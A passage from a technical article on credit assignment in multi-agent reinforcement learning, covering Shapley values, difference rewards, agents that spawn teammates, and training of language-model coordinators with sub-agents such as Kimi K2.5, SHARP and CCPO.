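where φ̂ᵢ is the predicted credit and σ is an increasing function, such as the logistic function, that equals 1/2 at zero. After the task, the system computes the Shapley values of the agents that took part and uses them to train the predictor.

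Eslami tested a simpler method, a greedy router that keeps adding the agent with the largest marginal contribution until no remaining agent would add more value than it costs. In a simulation with eight agents and 500 tasks, the router achieved 99.5% of the best possible net value with about two agents per task. Calling all eight for every task achieved 38.8%. With enough random error in the value estimates, the router's score fell to 79.2%.

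The score fell as low as 66% when certain pairs of agents earned a bonus for working together. The router evaluates one agent at a time, so it can miss agents that are useful only in combination. In the task that gives rewards of 0, 12 and 15 for one, two and three agents, and subtracts 1 per agent, the router would call no agents because the first adds nothing. Calling all three would give a net reward of 12.

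Predicted Shapley credit would not necessarily choose better teams. If either of two identical checkers can find an error worth 12, they are like the two workers on task A: each has a Shapley value of 6 before costs, but the second adds nothing to the first. Eslami proves that, when agents have diminishing returns, the gap between an agent's marginal contribution and its Shapley value is at most

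$$\Gamma_i=[U(\{i\})-U(\varnothing)]-[U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})]$$

and argues that agents with a large Γᵢ need the Shapley estimate for fair routing. For the two checkers, Γᵢ is 12. But whether to call the second checker depends on what it adds to the first, so the Shapley value is the less useful guide here, even if it is a fair way to divide credit afterwards. The predictor could learn to allow for this, since one of its inputs is the set of active agents, but it would then be predicting something other than the ordinary Shapley value.

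An agent with a low initial estimate may also never get a chance to correct it, because the system learns an agent's realised credit only when that agent takes part. The system calls an overrated agent often and soon corrects its estimate, but it gets little new evidence about an underrated one. Experience with similar agents may help.

This risk depends on how steep σ is. With the standard logistic function, a predicted credit of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of contact and −0.1 gives 48%. The best groups in the simulation had an average net value of only 0.675, so this function would hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones. Multiplying the predictions by 20 before applying the function would make the system more selective. But if two agents both deserved a credit of 0.1 and the predictor started at 0.3 for one and −0.3 for the other, the system would then contact the first almost every time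 and the second about once in 400 opportunities.

The logistic function never reaches zero, so the second agent would eventually be called. The greedy router, however, never calls an agent whose estimated contribution stays below its cost. Eslami's simulation could not show an agent being locked out this way, because the router's estimates did not depend on which agents it had called before.

Giving every agent a minimum chance of being contacted would limit the problem. At the simulation's penalty of 0.05 per call, contacting an otherwise ignored agent in 5% of tasks would add an average penalty of 0.0025 per task, plus any harm the agent did to the group's work. The system would also have to judge the agent in suitable groups, because an agent that is useful only with a particular partner would still look worthless if its few trials did not include that partner.

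## Agents that create other agents

*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Precup and Perkins, 2026) lets agents create new teammates, an action called spawning, whereas Eslami's router chooses among agents that already exist. In a team of fixed size, maximising the team's total reward is equivalent to maximising each member's equal share, because the total is always the same multiple of the share. When agents can change the size of the team, the two goals can conflict.

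### A population with an upper limit

The formal model sets a maximum number of agents, N, and adds a function that lists which of them are alive in each state. Every living agent can spawn. Spawning brings the unused agent with the lowest ID number to life, or does nothing if N agents are already alive.

Sharma and colleagues prove that every such game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. They treat the game as one with N permanent players, in which an agent that has not yet been created has a single action, "do nothing", and receives zero reward. A 1964 theorem by Fink then applies, because it allows a player's available actions to depend on the state.

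The proof needs the limit N because the theorem covers only a finite number of players. It does not show that an equilibrium is good for the team. In some equilibria, no agent spawns another, even though the team would receive more reward if one did.

### When the team gains but its members lose

The main experiments use a predator–prey game on a grid. Predators capture a prey animal when at least two of them are next to it, and an episode ends after 100 steps or when no prey is left. Every living predator receives a small penalty per step. The predators alive before a new one appears share the penalty for spawning it equally, so the new predator is not penalized for its own creation.

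The researchers compare two ways of rewarding a capture. The *size-constant payoff* gives every living predator the full reward, and the *size-inverse payoff* divides the reward equally among them.

Suppose a capture is worth 5, spawning carries a penalty of 10 and each predator loses 0.01 per step, as in the researchers' test of the divided reward. Two predators make 10 captures in 100 steps. If one of them spawns a third at the start, all three incur the step penalty for the whole episode. The table shows the result if the enlarged team makes 15 captures.

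| | Two predators, 10 captures | Three predators, 15 captures |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for captures | 50 | 75 |
| Spawning cost | 0 | 10 |
| Step costs | 2 | 3 |
| Team total | 48 | 62 |
| Each founder's return | 24 | 19 |
| Recruit's return | – | 24 |

The team gains 14, but each founder loses 5. If C is the number of captures with three predators, the third raises the team's total when

$$5C-10-3>48,\quad\text{or } C>12.2$$

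and raises a founder's own return when

$$\frac{5C}{3}-\frac{10}{2}-1>24,\quad\text{or } C>18$$

The team needs 2.2 extra captures to cover the recruit's costs. For a founder to benefit, the team must make 5 extra captures to keep the founder's share of the rewards from falling, and another 3 to recover its half of the spawning cost. If a team of three would make between 12.2 and 18 captures in total, never spawning is an equilibrium for the founders, even though the team would do better with the third member.

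The undivided reward creates the opposite problem. The researchers set the spawning cost at 50 in this version because the incentive to spawn would otherwise be very strong. In the same example, a third predator raises a founder's return if captures exceed 15, but it raises the sum of all the predators' returns if captures exceed 10.07, because the sum counts each capture once for every living predator. With 20 captures, a recruit that caught nothing would add 100 to the sum and subtract only 51, so an algorithm that maximises the sum can gain by adding useless agents.

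### What the predators learned

Sharma and colleagues started each team with two predators and allowed up to ten, on a grid with 42 prey. They compared VDN, which learns the sum of the agents' returns, with independent Q-learning (IQL), PPO and two versions of MAPPO.

With the divided reward, the algorithms that maximise each agent's own return avoided spawning. VDN settled at about six predators and achieved a high total return. The result fits the calculation above, but the comparison favours VDN because the researchers scored every algorithm on the total return, which is what VDN maximises. They did not train PPO on the total reward, which would have shown whether the algorithm or the divided reward caused it to avoid spawning.

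With the undivided reward, VDN and MAPPO filled the team to its limit of ten, while IQL and PPO did not. The researchers say that a team of ten predators also maximized each agent's own return, so IQL and PPO failed to learn a policy that would have earned each agent more. One plausible reason is that the penalty for recruiting comes at once (25 for each founder for the first recruit), while the extra captures come later and depend on what other agents do.

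VDN's full team is weaker evidence that it chooses team size well than its team of six. The summed return increases with the number of predators as well as with captures, and because the team reached its size limit, we can't tell how many more predators VDN would have added.

The researchers also had to adjust exploration, because an agent that picks random actions will sometimes spawn, and its recruits can spawn too. In VDN's training, agents acted at random 10% of the time. If all six actions had been equally likely in those steps, two predators that never spawned deliberately would have become about ten on average after 100 steps, ignoring the limit. The researchers therefore gave spawning its own probability, which rose during training to at most 5% of VDN's random actions. At that rate, the two predators would become only about three.

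The researchers also varied the starting number of predators and the limits across training episodes, so the algorithms trained on larger teams before the agents had learned when to create them. Each predator's observation included the number of prey, the number of living predators, everyone's previous actions and the number of recruits it had created. The researchers added the last two to keep credit assignment manageable.

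### Matching the team to the task

A team that can grow should be most useful when the amount of work varies. To test this, the researchers trained VDN on a larger grid where each episode started with 20, 40, 60 or 80 prey. They compared a team that could spawn new agents with fixed teams of two, four, six, eight and ten. To make the comparison fair, they subtracted 10 from a fixed team's score for each member beyond the second.

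No fixed team size suits every prey count. With 20 prey, the maximum reward is 100, and a team of ten loses 80 of that to the spawning penalty. With 80 prey, the same penalty is small compared with the maximum reward of 400. The spawning team performed about as well as the best fixed team at each prey count, and Sharma and colleagues report that its size rose almost linearly with the number of prey (R² = 0.95). However, the predators could observe the prey count directly, and the tests used the same four counts as training.

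The next experiment tested whether agents could create the right kind of teammate. It used level-based foraging, in which a group can collect a food item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. The team began with one agent of level 1 and one of level 2, and the food items had levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. A new agent has the same level as the agent that created it. If the level-2 agent creates one teammate, the team's levels add up to 5, enough for every item. If the level-1 agent creates it instead, they add up to only 4, and the team can't collect the level-5 item.

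VDN, PPO and MAPPO all learned to add exactly one level-2 agent, and IQL came close. PPO probably succeeded because the recruit also helps its parent. Agents that collect an item divide its value in proportion to their levels, so the parent can earn 2 from the level-4 item and 2 from the level-5 item, which the founders couldn't collect without the recruit. The parent's half of the spawning cost is only 0.5. It may lose some of the smaller items to the recruit, but it will usually gain more than it loses.

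The parent and recruit could share one network in both games, but in a third game, PuddleBridge, each agent had its own. A single agent has to cross a small map to reach a goal. In some episodes it can walk there through an open gate. When the gate is closed, the only route leads through puddles. An agent alone in a puddle cannot move on to the next one, but an agent standing on top of another can.

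Reaching the goal earns the team 10, spawning a partner subtracts 1, and each agent loses 0.1 per step. VDN, the only algorithm tested, learned to spawn a partner when the gate was closed and to walk alone when it was open. An agent maximizing only its own share of the reward should do the same. With the gate closed, the founder earns about 4 − 0.1T if it spawns a partner and crosses in T steps, but loses 10 if it stays alone and fails. With the gate open, it earns 10 − 0.1T by crossing alone in T steps.

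The team's interest therefore clearly conflicts with the individual agent's only in the predator–prey game with divided rewards. All results are averages over five training seeds, which is few for algorithms whose results can vary widely between runs.

### What happens to recruits when the parent is removed

Sharma and colleagues did not test difference rewards or Shapley values. The effect of a difference reward would follow from its definition, once the designer decides what happens to the recruits when the formula removes their parent.

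The usual difference reward, as in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), changes one agent's action at a single step and keeps the state the same, so any agents it created earlier stay in place. If the default action is to do nothing, a predator that spawns a recruit gets a difference reward of −10 at that step, because the team receives the spawning penalty before the recruit has caught anything. In later steps the recruit is part of the state, so it is present in both the real team and the imagined one. The parent then gets credit for the recruit's work only when that work depends on what the parent is doing at the time.

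The same choice arises when the formula removes the parent for a whole episode. The table covers the three tasks worked by hand, with one parent, one recruit and no penalty for spawning.

| Task | Parent's credit without a recruit | With a recruit that stays when the parent is removed | With a recruit that is removed too | Change in team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one worker is enough | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
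| B: two workers are needed | 0 | 12 | 12 | +12 |
| C: each worker adds 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | +4 |

If the recruit stays, an independent recruit adds nothing to its parent's credit, as on task C, so any penalty for spawning leaves the parent worse off. On task A, a redundant copy reduces the parent's credit to zero. The parent's credit rises by as much as the team's reward only on task B.

If the formula removes the recruit along with the parent, the parent's credit changes by exactly as much as the team's reward on all three tasks. This is because the subtracted amount does not depend on the parent's decision, just as it does not depend on an incumbent's decision to admit a newcomer if the formula removes the incumbent before that decision.

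In the example with two predators, the rules lead to quite different decisions:

| What a founder tries to maximise | Captures needed to justify a third predator |
|---|---|
| The team's total | More than 12.2 |
| Its own share of the divided reward | More than 18 |
| Difference reward, recruit stays | More than 20 |
| Difference reward, recruit removed too | More than 12.2 |

The third row assumes that the other founder and the recruit would still make 10 captures between them, and that the team has already incurred the spawning cost. Removing the parent then reduces the team's reward only slightly, because the parent has created its own replacement. This difference reward therefore discourages spawning even more than the divided reward does.

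### How far an agent's effects reach

Removing recruits along with the agent that created them fits the original theory of difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer called everything that an agent's behaviour influences, including later events, its "effect set". *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* describes a difference reward that sets the whole effect set to zero, as if the agent "had never existed".

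A parent's effect set contains its recruits, but it may also contain agents it did not create. For example, a predator affects a teammate when it blocks the teammate's path or scares off the teammate's prey. In a small team, every agent could soon be in every other agent's effect set. The formula would then subtract almost nothing, so each agent would receive nearly the whole team reward, including the noise that difference rewards are meant to remove.

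*Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* acknowledges that designers can often estimate only the most prominent part of an effect set, and allows them to leave out agents they know to be affected. With spawning, the estimated set could reasonably include the agents that an agent created, the agents those created, and so on, but not the other founders. This requires only a record of which agent created which.

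However, the credits then add up to more than the team earned. If a founder on task C creates an agent that creates a third, the three difference rewards are 12, 8 and 4. They total 24, twice the team's reward, because the third agent's work is counted in all three.

COMA would not need a rule about recruits if its critic predicted the team's total return accurately. As in the admission example, its baseline subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent takes, so spawning gets more credit whenever it raises the team's return. The critic would need data from teams of both sizes, which Sharma and colleagues' training would provide because it starts with varying numbers of agents.

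Even an accurate total would not show why spawning helped. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) divides the effect of one agent's action into a part that passes through all agents' later actions and a part that passes through changes in the state. In a game with spawning, the first part would include both the recruit's captures and the captures that other predators made or missed because they reacted to the recruit. A designer would have to separate these to measure the recruit's own contribution.

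### Sharing a recruit's credit with its parent

The Shapley value has a similar problem when players recruit others. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) studies players who can invite others to join a project. In one example, a player who could earn 1 alone invites someone who can only do the same job. As on task A, the Shapley value splits the credit equally, so the inviter receives less than they would have alone.

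Their remedy is the *permission Shapley value*, in which a player contributes to a group only if the group also contains everyone in the chain of invitations leading from that player back to a founder. In the example, the inviter keeps the full credit of 1 and the redundant player gets nothing. On task C, a parent and its recruit would get 6 and 2, so the parent receives half of the recruit's contribution of 4. The credits still add up to the team's reward, unlike difference rewards computed by removing each parent together with its recruits.

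Zhang and Zhao prove that inviting someone never lowers the inviter's credit, provided that each newcomer has a single inviter and adding players never lowers the team's reward. Spawning can break the second condition because it uses resources. The rule can also make recruiting too attractive. Suppose two founders do task B, each with a credit of 6, and one of them creates a third worker that the team does not need. Since the recruit counts only when its parent is present, the parent now belongs to every pair that can do the task. The parent's credit rises to 8, the other founder's falls to 2 and the recruit gets 2, although the team earns no extra reward.

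The predator–prey game has the same feature because a capture takes two predators. Under the permission Shapley value, founders might therefore compete to create recruits. A difference reward that removes the recruit along with its parent avoids this, because the parent's credit is 12 with or without the unnecessary third worker.

### Rewarding parents for their relatives

Another approach adds part of the offspring's reward to the parent's. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each agent a list of numbers that stands for its genes. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of genes they share:

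$$r_i^*=r_i+\sum_{j\ne i}h(g_i,g_j)\,r_j$$

where h is 1 for identical genes and 0 if no genes match. In their tests, agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they were sufficiently closely related, as biological theory predicts. The populations were fixed, so the experiments did not involve creating agents.

In the example with two predators and divided rewards, this formula gives the right incentive if all three agents have identical genes. Each founder then maximises the team's total and spawns if captures would exceed 12.2. But if a founder shares all its genes with its recruit and none with the other founder, it gains from spawning whenever captures would exceed 9.3. It would create a recruit even if the team then caught slightly less than before, because the founder and its recruit would collect two of the three shares. As with false identities in data markets, the gain comes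 at the expense of others, in this case the other founder.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) uses a related reward in a simulation where agents are born and die. At each step, an agent's reward is the number of living agents, each weighted by its genetic similarity to that agent. When an agent dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives that will outlive it, a form of posthumous credit. The algorithm estimates this final reward from the survivors' values, so it does not have to simulate the future.

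The researchers adapted VDN for families that grow and shrink by replacing its sum with a weighted average. This suits their reward because when agents have identical genes, each one already receives the count for the whole family, so a sum would count the same relatives once for every member. Summing the undivided capture reward in Sharma and colleagues' game causes the same double counting.

In the simplest version of the simulation, five families competed for food and attacked one another. Agents first learned to survive and later to spare their relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food and allowed the family to grow. An agent that received no credit after its death would have had no reason to do this.

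Sharma and colleagues' agents cannot make such a choice, because their teams can grow but never shrink. If prey became scarce mid-episode, predators created earlier would keep incurring the per-step penalty until the end. Sharma and colleagues leave combining creation and death to future work. Abrantes and colleagues' simulation includes both, but its agents reproduce automatically once they are fertile and have enough food, and they are rewarded for the number of their living relatives rather than for success at a shared task.

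## Language-model coordinators that create sub-agents

Sharma and colleagues' predators could create teammates in a grid world, up to a limit of ten agents. On real tasks, a coordinating language model can similarly break a request into parts and start a sub-agent for each one, deciding how many it needs while it works.

The main public example is Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI. In an example from *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a user asks for a web page about 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files. The coordinator starts 32 sub-agents, one for each file, and later starts nine more to cut clips. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches or running code. A simpler request may need no sub-agents, and the number can differ between two attempts at the same request.

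### Training only the coordinator

The coordinator has one special tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and written instructions, and another that gives the sub-agent a task. The sub-agent then works from its own record and returns a single message.

Only the coordinator learns. The sub-agents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their messages as observations, like the results of a web search. The Kimi Team chose this design partly because of credit assignment, since whether the final answer is correct does not show which sub-agents did good work. With fixed sub-agents, the algorithm never has to divide credit among them.

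The coordinator's reward has three parts:

$$r_{PARL}=\lambda_1\,r_{parallel}+\lambda_2\,r_{finish}+r_{perf}$$

The last term measures how well the system did the task. The other two each address a particular failure:

- **Serial collapse**, in which the coordinator does everything itself. This can happen if its first attempts at delegating go badly and it gives up before it learns to delegate well. The term r_parallel rewards it for starting sub-agents.
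- **Spurious parallelism**, in which the coordinator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly, just to collect the first reward. The term r_finish rewards it when sub-agents complete their subtasks.

A sub-agent can complete its subtask without contributing to the answer. For example, a coordinator could ask 50 sub-agents for today's date, and all 50 would complete the subtask. Neither term measures a sub-agent's contribution, which a difference reward would measure.

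The researchers therefore reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only task performance. As in the earlier example of admitting a newcomer, a coordinator that receives the full team reward has no reason to turn down useful help. It also has little reason to avoid useless help, unless that help makes the answer worse or uses up a limited resource.

### Counting parallel work by its longest branch

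The resource that K2.5's training limits is the number of *critical steps*. The researchers divide an attempt into stages. In each stage, the coordinator acts and may start a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. Only the slowest member of the group counts:

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S^{(t)}_{main}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{sub,i}\Bigr)$$

Here S_main is the number of steps the coordinator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i is the number taken by sub-agent i.

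Suppose a task involves reading twelve documents, and each takes ten steps. The coordinator needs one step to start any sub-agents and one to write the answer.

| How the coordinator divides the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| It reads everything itself | 121 | 121 |
| Four sub-agents read 9, 1, 1 and 1 documents | 92 | 122 |
| Four sub-agents read three documents each | 32 | 122 |
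| Twelve sub-agents read one document each | 12 | 122 |
| Twenty-four sub-agents, so that two read each document | 12 | 242 |

With a limit of 50 critical steps, the coordinator could finish only by dividing the work fairly evenly. The researchers also wrote training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits. They did not tell the model to use sub-agents.

The last two rows show a weakness of this measure. The researchers point out that extra sub-agents bring little benefit unless they shorten the longest branch, but the measure does not penalize adding them. Sharma and colleagues' predators, by contrast, were penalized for every recruit. K2.5's training separately penalizes long responses, but the formula uses the length of the model's own response, so it may not count what the sub-agents write.

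### What Moonshot reports

The table shows the scores of K2.5 working alone and with sub-agents.

| Benchmark | One agent | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts online) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the system with sub-agents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

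Much of the improvement on BrowseComp may come from managing memory better. A single agent can run out of room for its growing record of searches. When K2.5 could discard its history at that point, it scored 74.9 without any sub-agents, a gain of 14.3 points. Using sub-agents gained 17.8 points, or 3.5 more. The Kimi Team also describes sub-agents as a way of managing memory, because each one keeps its own record and returns only what matters.

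The comparison also does not hold computation constant. On BrowseComp, the coordinator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. The BrowseComp scores come from single runs, and Moonshot designed its own benchmark to suit parallel work.

The published description of the reward gives neither the starting values of λ₁ and λ₂ nor the schedule for reducing them. The results do not include a coordinator trained without one of the extra terms, so we cannot tell how much either term helped. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but this does not show that one caused the other.

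### Comparing attempts with different numbers of sub-agents

K2.5's training does not use a critic. The algorithm makes K attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

$$A_j=r(x,y_j)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}r(x,y_k)$$

where x is the task and yⱼ is the jth attempt. If six of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, the average is 0.75, so each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Methods of this kind are called group-relative.

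Because only the coordinator learns, each attempt supplies one training record, however many sub-agents it used. But every decision in that record gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt started 20 sub-agents and only five were useful, the decisions to start the other 15 also get an advantage of 0.25. The algorithm can identify those 15 as unnecessary only by comparing attempts, and only if unnecessary sub-agents lower the reward.

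Training the sub-agents as well is more complicated. *Mosaic* (2026) points out that most group-relative methods assume each attempt is one continuous record. An attempt with a coordinator and five trained sub-agents produces six records.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called M-GRPO for this case. One language model plans and delegates searches to a second. For each question, the program makes eight attempts, then randomly duplicates or drops sub-agent records so that each attempt has exactly eight. It then compares the planner's rewards with the planner's average and the sub-agents' rewards with a separate average.

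The adjustment is mainly meant to give the training program batches of a fixed size, but it also gives each attempt equal weight in the sub-agents' average. Suppose a correct attempt used two sub-agents, each with a reward of 0.8, and a wrong attempt used eight, each with a reward of 0.4. The plain average over all ten is 0.48. After the program copies the correct attempt's two records until there are eight, the average is 0.6, halfway between the two attempts' rewards.

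The drawback of duplicating records is that if an attempt used only one sub-agent, its record counts eight times, including whatever was due to luck. Weighting each record by eight divided by the number of sub-agents in its attempt would have the same effect on average, without discarding any data. The rule as stated does not cover attempts with no sub-agents, because they have nothing to copy.

M-GRPO also does not measure what each sub-agent contributed. A sub-agent's reward is weighted 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.4 for whether the planner's final answer was correct, and 0.5 for another language model's rating of the sub-agent's work. A useless search therefore still earns 0.4 if the final answer is right. Hong and colleagues explain that a higher weight on the final answer would penalize good searches for mistakes elsewhere, while a higher weight on the rating would reward work that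 does not help the team.

The researchers found that training both models worked better than training only the planner on all three of their benchmarks. Both versions earned higher rewards in training than a single agent. This suggests that keeping the sub-agents fixed, as Moonshot did, avoids the credit problem but lowers performance somewhat. However, the experiment used much smaller models than K2.5, and training the sub-agents also added information from the model that rated their work. The researchers report these results only as curves.

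They also found that training improved with the adjustment to eight records, but the version without it was an earlier one that also learned from outdated data, so the comparison cannot show how much the adjustment itself helped.

### Credit for individual sub-agents

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which measures each sub-agent's contribution by removing it from a recorded attempt. One language model plays both the planner and the workers, with different instructions for each role. The credit for worker m in attempt τ is

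$$\text{credit}_m=R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and τ^∖m is the same attempt with the worker's part masked. The paper calls this an approximation of the Shapley value, but the formula is a difference reward, so two workers who could each have found the answer alone both get 0, as on task A.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as zero. The table shows the planner's credit for correct attempts if the constant of proportionality is 1.

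| Workers | Workers' credits | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| One, needed for the answer | 1 | 1 |
| Three, all needed | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| One needed and three useless | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/4 |
| Two, either of which is enough | 0, 0 | 0 |

Averaging discourages the planner from starting useless workers, and it removes any gain from splitting a job into more necessary parts. But it also discourages backups, because a planner that adds a second worker to check the first loses all of this credit if either could have found the answer alone. The planner and workers also receive a reward for the correct answer and one for using tools properly, so the overall incentive depends on how the designer weights the three.

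Like K2.5's training, SHARP compares attempts in groups, but it calculates a separate average for each agent. These averages are harder to apply when the number of workers varies, because the third worker might look up a date in one attempt and check a calculation in another, and an attempt with two workers has no third worker.

With an eight-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks. The strongest baseline, MATPO, which gives every agent the same reward, averaged 30.81. The difference was 3.76 points on one benchmark and only 0.19 on another. SHARP's extra reward for using tools may explain some of the gain. The share of workers that harmed the result fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

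*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CCPO for a fixed team of two. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the reward for this answer minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's signal combines the team's result with the Solver's result when working alone.

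The researchers compared CCPO with a shared reward on mathematics problems:

| Training algorithm | Comparisons | CCPO better | Equal | Shared reward better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| GSPO | 15 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

With GRPO, CCPO scored 1 to 2.2 points higher on the main test of 500 problems for all four models. Some of the larger differences are on a small test where scores change in steps of 2.5 points, so a 10-point lead may come from only four questions. CCPO also used more computation because the Solver has to answer each question again without the Thinker.

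A full Shapley calculation would not necessarily improve on these simpler estimates. In an experiment with GPT-5 specialists, Hu and colleagues found that sampled Shapley values did worse than difference rewards, although they did not use either to train the models.

### Removing an agent whose messages others have read

An agent can still influence a conversation after its last message. Suppose worker 1 finds the name of a company, and the planner puts that name in worker 2's instructions. Worker 2 then finds the answer, which is the year the company was founded.

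SHARP masks worker 1 but keeps the other agents and their interactions. The company's name is still in worker 2's instructions, so the system can still produce the right answer. Worker 1's credit is then 1 − 1 = 0, although the team could not have answered without worker 1.

The alternative is to rerun the attempt from just before worker 1 started, leaving worker 1 out. If the system then fails, worker 1's credit is 1 − 0 = 1. Designers face the same choice when they remove a predator that has created recruits.

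The choice also affects what worker 1 learns:

| What worker 1 does | Credit with masking | Credit with a new run |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the name | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Fails to find it | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

With masking, worker 1 gets no individual credit for succeeding, because its success also raises the amount that the formula subtracts. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the counterfactual result leaves the average policy update unchanged, as subtracting COMA's baseline does, if that result does not depend on what the removed agent did. CCPO meets this condition because the Solver starts again from the original question. Masking can violate it when another agent has already used the masked agent's message.

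However, new runs take a lot of compute, and their results are noisy. If the system would succeed without worker 1 in 60% of new runs, then after a successful attempt, a single new run gives worker 1 a credit of 0 with 60% probability and 1 with 40% probability. The average of 0.4 is correct, but the algorithm would need many runs to estimate it well. With eight attempts at a task and 100 sub-agents in each, even one new run per sub-agent would add 800 runs.

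### What outsiders have tested

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys research and public information about commercial systems up to May 2026. It describes Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained coordinator, but treats its figures as company claims that nobody has independently reproduced, including those for a later version, K2.6, which Moonshot says can use 300 sub-agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding systems that run several agents at once, but their public documents do not reveal whether they train the coordination.

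Of the 84 works in the survey, 23 assign credit or another training signal to whole agents, eight to the coordinator and only two to individual messages. One of those two estimates what would have happened without the message. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a coordinator to decide when to stop. The collection is selective, so these counts do not describe the whole field.

Moonshot released the trained K2.5 model, so outsiders can test how well it coordinates, although they have not reproduced its training. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as coordinators on eight kinds of task. K2.5 came ninth with an average score of 32.81, and GPT-5.4 came first with 50.49. K2.5 did relatively well at finding the causes of computer failures and at a treasure hunt, but scored only 12.05 on a version of WideSearch, where GPT-5.4 scored 38.67.

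This is compatible with Moonshot's own WideSearch result because the conditions were very different. Gao and colleagues barred the coordinator from using tools itself and hid part of the task from it. Its sub-agents came from a shared pool of other models, whereas K2.5 had trained with versions of itself. The test measures how well K2.5's skill transfers to unfamiliar sub-agents, which is closer to ad hoc teamwork.

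K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but some models that ran fewer saved more time. K2.5 may have learned to start sub-agents even when they do not shorten the work. The unfamiliar setup could also explain the result, and the researchers did not test a version of K2.5 from before its coordination training.

The models were generally worst at combining their sub-agents' results. This affects credit assignment because SHARP and CCPO score an agent by the final answer. If a coordinator ignores a correct message, removing the sub-agent that wrote it doesn't change the answer, so the sub-agent gets no credit for good work.
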